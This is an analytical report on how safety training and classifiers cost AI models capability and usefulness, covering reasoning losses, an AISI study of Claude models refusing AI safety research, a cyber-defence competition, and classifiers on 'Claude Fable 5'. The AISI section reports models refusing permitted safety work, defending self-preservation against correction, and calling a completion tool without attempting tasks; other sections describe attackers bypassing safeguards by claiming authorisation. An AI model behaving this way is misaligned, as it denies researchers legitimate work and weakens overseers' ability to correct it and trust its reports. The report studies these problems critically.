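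The method also deals directly with conflicts between gradients. Let s be the change of weights that would improve safety fastest and r the one that would improve reasoning fastest. When the two conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, SAVeR² replaces s with

s − ((s · r)/|r|²) r,

which removes the part of s that points against r. For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 4), then s · r = −3 and the corrected step is (0, 4). The step still improves safety, though less than before, and to a first approximation it leaves reasoning alone.

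The remaining damage comes from the curvature that the approximation ignores. This damage shrinks with smaller steps, and Sun and colleagues prove a limit on it. But r comes from the reasoning problems in the training set, so the proof doesn't cover abilities those problems don't exercise. The 6-point loss on LiveCodeBench shows that coding can suffer even when the training includes coding problems.

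Correcting the gradients seems to account for only part of the benefit. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, and its coding score was about 1 point lower. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the MATH500 score by the same amount and the coding score by 3.6 points. Including mathematics and coding problems in safety training may therefore be at least as important as correcting the gradients.

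The table compares the reasoning averages for rewriting and SAVeR². The two teams used different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Remedy | Model size (billion weights) | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten DirectRefusal | 7 | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal | 32 | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
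| SAVeR², compared with STAR-1 | 7 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| SAVeR², compared with STAR-1 | 14 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² comes closest to eliminating the loss of reasoning ability, but its loss was much smaller to begin with. It also takes more work than rewriting, which needs only the model itself and a filter, because it requires a grader, sets of reasoning problems and a full run of reinforcement learning.

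Refusal training that only slightly reduces a model's reasoning ability can still have other side effects. SAVeR² initially made the model decline 48% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from about 5%. Adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22%, but also lowered the safety score from 99.0 to 96.1.

### Whether the tax is inherent

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause, and notes that a slight loss remains even with the remedies it reviews. It is too early to define the loss as inevitable. After training on 1,000 examples, s1.1-32B lost 31 points with one dataset and 7 with another. Training on STAR-1 lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests and a different one's by 4 points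 in Sun and colleagues'. A loss that varies this much must depend heavily on the data, the model and the training method.

There is also no obvious reason why refusing harmful requests should make a model worse at math. A separate classifier can block those requests without changing the main model, so a system can both refuse and reason well. The conflict comes from adding refusal to the same weights that do the reasoning, through a short, narrow round of training at the end. Ten examples were enough to raise the safety score of s1.1-7B from 38 to between 88 and 98, depending on the dataset, so much of the damage from training on a thousand may have been unnecessary. But the ten examples also made the model refuse many safe questions, so using fewer isn't a complete solution.

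Some loss of ability is harder to avoid when harmful and useful tasks overlap, as chemical weapons work and ordinary chemistry do. Mathematics problems don't overlap with harmful requests in this way, and most of the loss in these experiments was on mathematics and science tests, so most of it looks avoidable. It is less certain that a developer can eliminate the loss entirely, because the tests are too small to distinguish a half-point loss from none.

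### From small open models to frontier models

Huang and colleagues found the large losses using a simplified process that put safety training last, included no reasoning problems and relied on supervised fine-tuning. They based the order of the stages on DeepSeek's description of how it made R1, but DeepSeek's final stage used reinforcement learning and also aimed to improve reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

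Sun and colleagues tested two standard forms of reinforcement learning with a single safety reward. On the 14-billion-parameter model, these lowered reasoning scores by about 1 point, compared with 4.7 for STAR-1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they lowered scores by 3.4 and 3.8 points, close to STAR-1's 4.0. Reinforcement learning may therefore harm reasoning less than STAR-1, but not reliably.

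Using a larger model doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear as models grew, but they trained for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, which could easily improve test scores. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the tax from STAR-1 rose from 2.5 to 4.0 to 4.7 points as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 to 14 billion weights. When Xie and colleagues used DirectRefusal, the larger of their two models lost much less in mathematics than the smaller one but more in science.

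The result closest to frontier scale is for DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. After SAVeR² training, its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of its responses whose reasoning properly identified the danger in a request rose from 38% to 73%. The safety gain is worth a drop of that size, but MMLU depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning, so it could miss the kind of loss that Huang and colleagues found.

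*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. A model can evidently both reason well and refuse reliably. The comparison doesn't show whether refusal training weakened these models' reasoning, because nobody outside the companies knows how well they would have reasoned without it.

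Anthropic already tests "helpful-only" versions of its models alongside the ones it releases. Comparing the two on hard mathematics and coding problems would give a much better estimate of how much refusal training reduces frontier models' reasoning ability than extrapolating from s1.1-32B. Companies have not published such comparisons, but a loss of 30 points in a frontier model seems very unlikely, since the company would notice it and change the training. A loss of 1 or 2 points is plausible and could easily go unnoticed among the other changes between releases.

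## Refusals of safety research and cyber defence

Refusal training can make a model less useful to people trying to prevent harm. Someone who studies deception in AI systems has to write about deception, and a security analyst has to read attackers' code, so their requests resemble the ones that refusal training teaches a model to decline. Over-refusal is a nuisance for anyone, but in these fields it may also weaken the protection that refusals are supposed to provide.

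### A simulated AI laboratory

AI companies use their own models as research assistants, including for research on making later models safer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in this role. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. All four date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the research.

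Each tested model worked in an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with instructions that described the model as running inside Anthropic. A second model played the human user and invented the output of any software the tested model called.

The researchers varied four features of the scenarios. The research aim was either related to safety, such as weakening a model's tendency to preserve itself, or general, such as improving a model's mathematics. The activity might be writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors. The research concerned either the tested model, which an altered version might then replace, or a different model. The tested model worked either with a user or alone.

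The aim of the research affected refusals most. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview refused safety research much more often than general research. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and GPT-5 did not show a similar pattern. Removing the threat of replacement had no overall effect.

These results don't show how often the models would refuse safety research in general. The team chose the safety aims because earlier work with Sonnet 4.5 and a version of the Opus 4.5 preview suggested that these aims would provoke unusual behaviour. The hard prompts in OR-Bench have the same limitation. The choice of aims may also exaggerate the gap between models, because the team didn't choose any aims for their likely effect on GPT-5 or Opus 4.1.

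The model playing the user also caused some refusals. Its instructions were to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task more troubling. For example, it turned a project on improving mathematics into one on solving students' homework for them. When the team removed these instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more.

### The reasons the models gave

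Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview gave three main reasons for refusing:

- They objected to the aim of the research. For example, they often stated that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances and worth keeping.
- They stated that a model shouldn't take part in its own training, and that people should approve and oversee such work.
- They called the task too broad, because it would directly change production models (those in actual use) or their training data. Sometimes they offered recommendations but left the changes to staff at Anthropic.

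The reason a model gives for refusing may not be the actual cause. If concern about its own training had caused many of the refusals, they should have been less common when the research was about a different model, but overall they weren't. Perhaps a model that is going to refuse anyway gives whichever objection fits the task. Souly and colleagues also point out that a model might see any new model as a possible replacement for itself.

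The Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly less often when it reasoned before answering, while reasoning had little effect on Sonnet 4.5's refusals. In its reasoning, the Opus preview sometimes raised the possibility of refusing, then wrote that it was overthinking and should just do the task. The effect of reasoning varied by research aim, and it increased refusals for some aims.

When the models worked alone, they had a tool for reporting that they had finished, which Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often used without attempting the task. An automatic message then asked them to continue, and after two or three of these messages they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and started work. A refusal that a standard reminder can reverse won't do much to stop a persistent attacker, but it will still delay a researcher who takes the first answer as final.

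The team also encountered two refusals in its own work. In the first, someone asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the study's scenarios. The model declined on the grounds that the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. This looks like a clear mistake, since formatting a description gives nobody a new way to cause harm.

In the second case, a researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing the integrity of evaluations, until the researcher wrote a file of questions and answers explaining why the work was important. The Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the file. Souly and colleagues describe such cases as rare. They still matter because these two refusals happened outside any test, whereas models can often recognise the simulated safety scenarios as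 tests.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on refusals to assist with AI safety research.

### A cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 conversations in which the students asked language models for help. It covered three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Because the competition authorises the students' work, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

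The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2% of the total. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. Among tasks, the rate was highest for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for log analysis (studying records of activity on a system).

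These figures include flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that avoided useful details. Campbell and colleagues identified all of these automatically by searching for stock phrases.

To check this detector, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The detector had flagged half of them as refusals, but the researchers, by majority vote, labelled only 35% as refusals. The detector and the majority vote agreed on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged answers weren't refusals and that 5 of the other 100 were.

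Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds doesn't follow for the overall rate. The detector flagged only 12% of the full dataset, so the hand-labelled sample must have contained a much higher proportion of flagged answers than the dataset as a whole. If the detector's error rates are the same throughout the dataset, about 190 of the 291 flagged answers are real refusals and it missed about 105 others, so the overall refusal rate is still roughly 12%.

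The comparisons between tasks are less reliable. The detector counts any answer containing the words "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a good analysis of malware might well contain them. The high refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be partly due to false positives.

### Attack-related words

The researchers also compared requests that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", with requests that contained none. They did the same for statements of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

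| Feature of the request | Refused with it (%) | Refused without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related word | 30.5 | 11.2 |
| Statement of authorisation | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Statement of authorisation, in requests with an attack-related word | 50.0 | 28.7 |

The models refused 30.5% of requests with attack-related words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) were about 3.5 times as high for requests with those words.

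The paper describes the two groups of requests as "semantically equivalent", but they were different requests made at different moments in the competition. A student who writes "payload" may well want something closer to an attack than a student who is setting up a firewall. To isolate the effect of the word, the researchers would have to change only that word in a request. Their published rewriting results concern only authorisation.

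Vocabulary can't explain most of the refusals, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post about the study, calls it the strongest signal in the data. An overall refusal rate of 12.2% means that only about 120 requests can have contained one of the 11 words, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals.

The paper's own analysis supports this. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, then measured how often each classifier scored a refused request higher than an answered one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. A classifier that used only the attack-related words and authorisation statements did it 57% of the time, and one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did it 83% of the time. So refusals depended much more on what a request was about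 than on a few particular words.

### What stating authorisation changed

Students who stated that they had authorisation got more refusals than those who didn't. The most striking figure, 50% for requests that also contained an attack-related word, is very weak evidence because it rests on only about ten requests. The definition of a statement of authorisation was also loose, since it included the phrase "our network" and the word "pentest" (an authorised attack that tests a system's defences). People who mention a pentest may be asking for riskier things.

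Campbell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the authorisation statement from that of the task. They had a language model remove the authorisation from refused requests and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the drop amounts to only about ten requests. If the researchers retried only the refused requests, chance alone would lower the rate, because some would get an answer on a second attempt even without rewriting. They report no control in which they sent the original requests again unchanged.

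In one example, a student wanted to train competitors for a cybersecurity competition and asked Llama for a "sprayer", a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but it helped after the request was rewritten to describe a "cybersecurity challenge" and the wish to "enhance our skills". Neither version of the request shows who owns the network.

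It is therefore uncertain whether stating authorisation made refusals more likely, but these results show no sign that it helped. The only context that seemed to help was a description of an attack already under way. Campbell reports that this made the models somewhat more willing to answer, but not when the request also contained attack-related words or a statement of authorisation.

### Whether refusal training is the cause

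Neither study compares the same model with and without refusal training, so neither can show how much that training contributed to the refusals. Some kind of post-training almost certainly caused most of them, because base models don't particularly tend to decline requests, but it may not have been refusal training. When a Claude model defends self-preservation, the cause could be training on the values Anthropic wants its models to have, or writing about AI in the pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues found can change how a model behaves.

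Souly and colleagues showed that the research aim affects refusals by varying the aim and testing the same models. Campbell and colleagues showed that three widely used models refused a noticeable share of legitimate requests from real people under pressure, but their data provide much less evidence about why the models refused.

Anthropic could test the causal claim by giving the competition requests to both a released model and its "helpful-only" version, several times each, and having people label the answers. The difference between the two models' answers would measure how much the training against harmful requests hinders defenders. The test would also need real attackers' requests on the same subjects, to measure how much the training hinders attackers.

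### Authorisation that a model can't verify

A model usually sees only text, and an attacker can type "I'm authorised" as easily as a defender can. According to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the security team Cisco Talos found that real attackers mostly got past models' safeguards by claiming to have permission.

A claim of authorisation can even be a reason for *more* suspicion. By Bayes' rule,

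odds of an attacker after the claim = odds before × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | defender).

Suppose that 1% of the people asking for a certain kind of help are attackers, and that half of the attackers but only 5% of the defenders claim authorisation. The first two numbers are invented, but 5% is roughly the share of competition requests that included such a claim. The probability that someone is an attacker then rises from 1% to about 9% if they claim authorisation.

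Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned something like this from jailbreak attempts, in which attackers often falsely claim authorisation. They regard this response as a failure, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. It would be a mistake for a model to refuse without considering the stakes, because 91% of the people making the claim in this example are still defenders. If helping an attacker does harm H and helping a defender does good B, helping is worthwhile on average when 0.09H is less than 0.91B, or when H is less than about ten times B. Explaining a suspicious log entry would probably pass this test, but providing a working password sprayer might not.

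Campbell and colleagues prefer that models receive authorisation as a signal from the surrounding system rather than as a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in this direction with programmes under which their models refuse verified security professionals less often.

The same argument supports some of the refusals in the simulated laboratory. A model told to change a production model's training data can't tell whether anyone responsible has approved the change. A careful employee would ask for human approval too, and a real laboratory could easily satisfy the request.

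It doesn't support refusing to weaken self-preservation on the grounds that self-preservation is worth keeping. No approval would resolve that objection, and developers need to be able to correct a model's tendencies even when the model generates arguments for keeping them. Refusing openly is still much better than secretly doing the work badly, because the researcher then knows that the work hasn't been done.

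### Delays and less careful models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they couldn't use leading commercial models for this because the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The disclosure doesn't specify whether the models themselves refused or separate classifiers blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which they ran on their own computers.

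The task here was log analysis, the only one for which Campbell and colleagues found no refusals. The students' questions about logs probably contained few real attack commands, so models may still refuse to analyse logs from a serious incident.

Bianco (2026) claims in *The safety penalty*, a Cisco Talos article, that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. The company doesn't mention a delay in its own account, and says AI finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. But as Bianco points out, Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and most organisations couldn't switch so easily.

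Delays may be worse when a defender relies on an autonomous agent. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent might fail silently and report the job as done. The models in the simulated laboratory behaved similarly when they used the completion tool without attempting the task.

Attackers can avoid these problems by using an open-weight model with few restrictions or by removing a model's refusals. This weakens the case for refusing, because the H in the calculation above should include only the *additional* harm an attacker can do with this model. Refusing prevents almost nothing and still delays the defender if another model would help equally well, but it may prevent a great deal if the refusing model is much more capable than the alternatives. Bianco argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, which would make refusals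 harder to justify, but he offers no measurements.

Defenders can also switch to open-weight models, and some have. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, security professionals complain that even after verification the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The head of one security firm argues that this pushes law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, which they can use without a provider's approval.

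Confidentiality is another reason for the move. Crowdfense, another firm in the report, does its vulnerability research on its own systems to keep its findings private, since an undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in keeping the attackers' data and its own stolen credentials in-house. It advises other defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

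## Safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

The refusals in the simulated laboratory came from the model itself. A developer can also leave much of the screening to safety classifiers, which don't affect the main model's abilities but can keep people from getting its answers. Claude Fable 5 is a large-scale example. Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology when it released the model in June 2026, then revised the classifiers several times over the following months.

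### From written rules to a fallback

Each classifier starts with written rules for what to block and what to allow. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution, though they are separate from Claude's constitution. Since August 2026, for example, the biology classifier has generally allowed questions about symptoms and lab results and blocked virology research.

The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Anthropic's researchers had a language model write many examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers. They trained classifiers on these examples and then chose a threshold, as developers do with a toxicity filter. If Anthropic changes the rules, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without having people relabel thousands of conversations.

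Fable 5's classifiers screen the user's requests and the model's output. For this release, Anthropic added classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and the development of frontier AI models.

The response to a flag depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can turn on automatic fallback or write their own. Some other Claude products always fall back and record the switch as an event in the session.

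### What earlier classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so few that the true increase could plausibly be 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced both the added computation and the refusals by screening in two stages. The first check uses little computation and examines every exchange. The second classifier uses more and examines only the exchanges that the first flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first check adds 1% to the computation needed to run the model, the second adds 25%, and the first flags 4% of exchanges. The average added computation is then 1% + 4% × 25% = 2%, instead of 25% for running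 the second classifier on everything. The researchers reported that their final system used about one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

The low-compute check can be a linear probe, which reads activations the main model has already computed. A classifier could look more robust just because it blocked more of everything, so the researchers set each design to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how many attacks succeeded. At that setting, their best probe was nearly as robust as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model.

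### Why most flags are mistakes

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service has one million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The classifier would flag 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones.

- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 harmful sessions.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 sessions.

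Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 flags are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five correct flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 5,000 incorrect ones.

A second check can help much more. If an equally accurate classifier examined only the flagged sessions, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. If both made the same mistakes, the second would remove none of the false alarms. The benefit therefore depends on how independent the errors are, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do.

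A classifier can be worthwhile even if it raises many false alarms. Let H be the harm that a correct flag prevents and c the harm that a mistaken one causes. The classifier is worthwhile if 95H is greater than 9,999c, so H has to be more than about 105 times c. The harm from helping someone build a biological weapon could easily be that large. Fallback also lowers c, because a user who gets a slightly worse answer loses less than one who gets no answer. But H excludes any harm that the fallback model would have enabled anyway.

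### The launch in June 2026

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but for Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it made the change because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. The underlying model was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though it had no specific training for the task. That skill is useful in gene therapy, which uses such viruses to deliver genes, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

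Anthropic judged that the unrestricted model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for its earlier models. It also believed Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every restricted subject, while the 0.38-point increase from 2025 came from classifiers with a much narrower target. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone who only wanted help with essays might never see a fallback, while a biologist would see one in almost every session.

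The classifiers flagged some plainly harmless questions. A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch, and the system switched to the weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if its rules allow the flagged content, which is a narrower definition than a biologist might expect. The rules deliberately restrict dual-use research, which could lead to a medicine or a weapon. So when a vaccine researcher asks about growing a virus and gets a fallback, the flag isn't a false positive, even though the researcher has done nothing wrong. Counts of false positives therefore leave out much of the disruption to legitimate science.

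### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic planned to secretly weaken Claude Fable 5's answers on frontier model development. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original system card, which lists changing the user's prompt and steering the model's activations among the methods. Unlike with the other safeguards, Fable 5 itself would still have answered, so testers could not have detected the weakening by looking for a switch to another model.

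The safeguard targeted a narrow range of work, such as designing AI chips and building the software for pretraining. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the system card, the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic.

That small percentage did little to reassure critics. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Their reaction makes sense, because a secret safeguard can undermine trust even in answers it doesn't affect. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a model can't tell whether it is the model's best attempt or a result of the safeguard.

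Secrecy had a practical advantage, because a visible fallback gives people information about what triggers the classifier, and a developer may have to block more broadly to compensate. Anthropic nevertheless dropped the secrecy plan the day after the launch and added the visible fallback to the system card on 11 June.

### A stricter cyber classifier

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier.

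Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. By its own account, blocking this behaviour therefore prevented almost no additional harm, so H in the earlier calculation was close to zero. The extra false alarms may still have been worthwhile if the new classifier helped end the export controls.

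Anthropic defends blocking such borderline requests as part of a "safety margin". It allows only requests that look very clearly safe, so if the classifier fails in some small way, the request that gets through is likely to be a borderline one, which is probably harmless. This is a good reason to have some margin, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be.

### The August and September revisions

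In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's own tests. By then, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

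The change mainly helped patients, students and healthcare workers. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If Anthropic tested both versions on the same requests, an 85% reduction means most of the fallbacks under the launch classifier were for requests Anthropic later considered safe enough for Fable 5 to answer. The company doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after the change. It says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but without detection rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing requests more accurately and how much from blocking less.

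Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. Its August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be true if such requests caused nearly all of the fallbacks, but a professional biologist would learn very little from the second one.

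Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and a revised cyber classifier. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirected requests to exploit them and requests for penetration testing. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

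Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber capabilities. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, reports in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* that the company deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. This safety measure in training may have reduced over-refusal at deployment, because a model less useful to attackers needs less screening. But Opus 5 differs from Fable 5.1 in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

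### Benchmark scores from two models

When a classifier sends a benchmark question to another model, the tester has to decide whose answer to count. Let r be the share of questions that the classifier flags, F the main model's accuracy on the other questions, and O the fallback model's accuracy on the flagged ones. There are three reasonable scores:

- With fallback answers included, the score is (1 − r)F + rO. This is what a user of the whole system gets.
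- With every refusal counted as a failure, the score is (1 − r)F. This is what a user gets without fallback.
- On the unflagged questions alone, the score is F.

None of these shows how well the main model would do on the full test without the classifier, because nobody has seen its answers to the flagged questions.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in *The Batch*, reports that independent evaluators treated fallbacks differently when they scored Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, and included the fallback answers in its scores. Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, published scores both with fallback answers and with refusals counted as failures. The results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that models carry out with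 software tools, were given both for all tasks and for those that Fable 5 completed without help from Opus 4.8.

| Test | With fallback answers (%) | Refusals as failures (%) | Fable 5 alone, unflagged tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14 | 74.92 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18 | 55.56 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0 | – | 22.8 |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with fallback answers and 94th without them. If both scores describe the same set of answers, the formulas show roughly how many questions the classifiers blocked. The strict score gives (1 − r)F = 0.5556, and the difference between the scores gives rO = 0.3762. Since neither F nor O can be more than 1, the classifiers must have blocked between 38% and 44% of the questions, and Fable 5 got at least 89% of the others right. A reader who saw only the score of 55.56% might conclude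 that the model was bad at science.

By contrast, the overall Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points when refusals counted as failures.

The results from Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the tasks that involved a fallback, the pass rate was 17.6%. If those were 35% of all tasks, the combined score would be about 21%, but the published figure is 22.0%, so the evaluators may have counted or weighted the tasks differently. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by one percentage point on the tasks it completed alone and by two points on the full set, where GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

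Evaluators could easily miss the switch between models. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Kaplan's warning about updates under an unchanged model name also applies to classifiers, because a benchmark score can go out of date when the developer changes one. According to Rentier Digital, a personal blog, a project called BridgeMind reran its coding benchmark the day after Fable 5 returned in July, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The new classifier had rerouted 9 of the 12 debugging tasks, which BridgeMind scored as zero. Perfect scores on the other three would average only 25.0 across all 12, so the score can't be a simple average, but the rerouting explains most of the fall.

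Anthropic's own comparisons of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give a cleaner measure of how much the classifiers lower scores. The two models share the same weights, so the comparison is close to fair. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The classifiers therefore appear to have lowered the score by about 5 points, even though Opus 4.8 completed the flagged cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for the next versions on a test of scientific computing tasks. The gap on that test was only 0.7 points, 74.6% against 75.3%, so the effect depends heavily on what the test covers.

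### The data-retention rule

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch because of a rule Anthropic had introduced separately from the classifiers. Under this rule, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from models of this class for 30 days. The foundation keeps some of its questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and it wouldn't send those questions to a company that would store them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some other evaluators also withheld their private questions because of the rule.

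Anthropic said it wouldn't train on the stored data. It wanted the data for detecting attacks spread across many requests and for finding and reducing false positives. The retention rule is therefore a safety intervention with its own side effects. It would have kept ARC Prize from testing the model even if the classifiers had never flagged anything.

The two measures also depend on each other. Stored conversations can help Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, so dropping the retention rule could cause more false alarms. In September, the company announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where automated monitoring can still check it. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without data retention.

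### Access for vetted professionals

Anthropic's main remedy for professionals blocked by the classifiers is to check who they are. Through an access programme, it can review a person's employer and purpose before the conversation starts, so the system doesn't have to rely on claims in the prompt.

The Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, with biology safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards remain in place, including those for cybersecurity. The Cyber Verification Program does much the same for security teams. At first it covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, but by the release of Mythos 5.2, approved teams could also apply to use the Mythos models.

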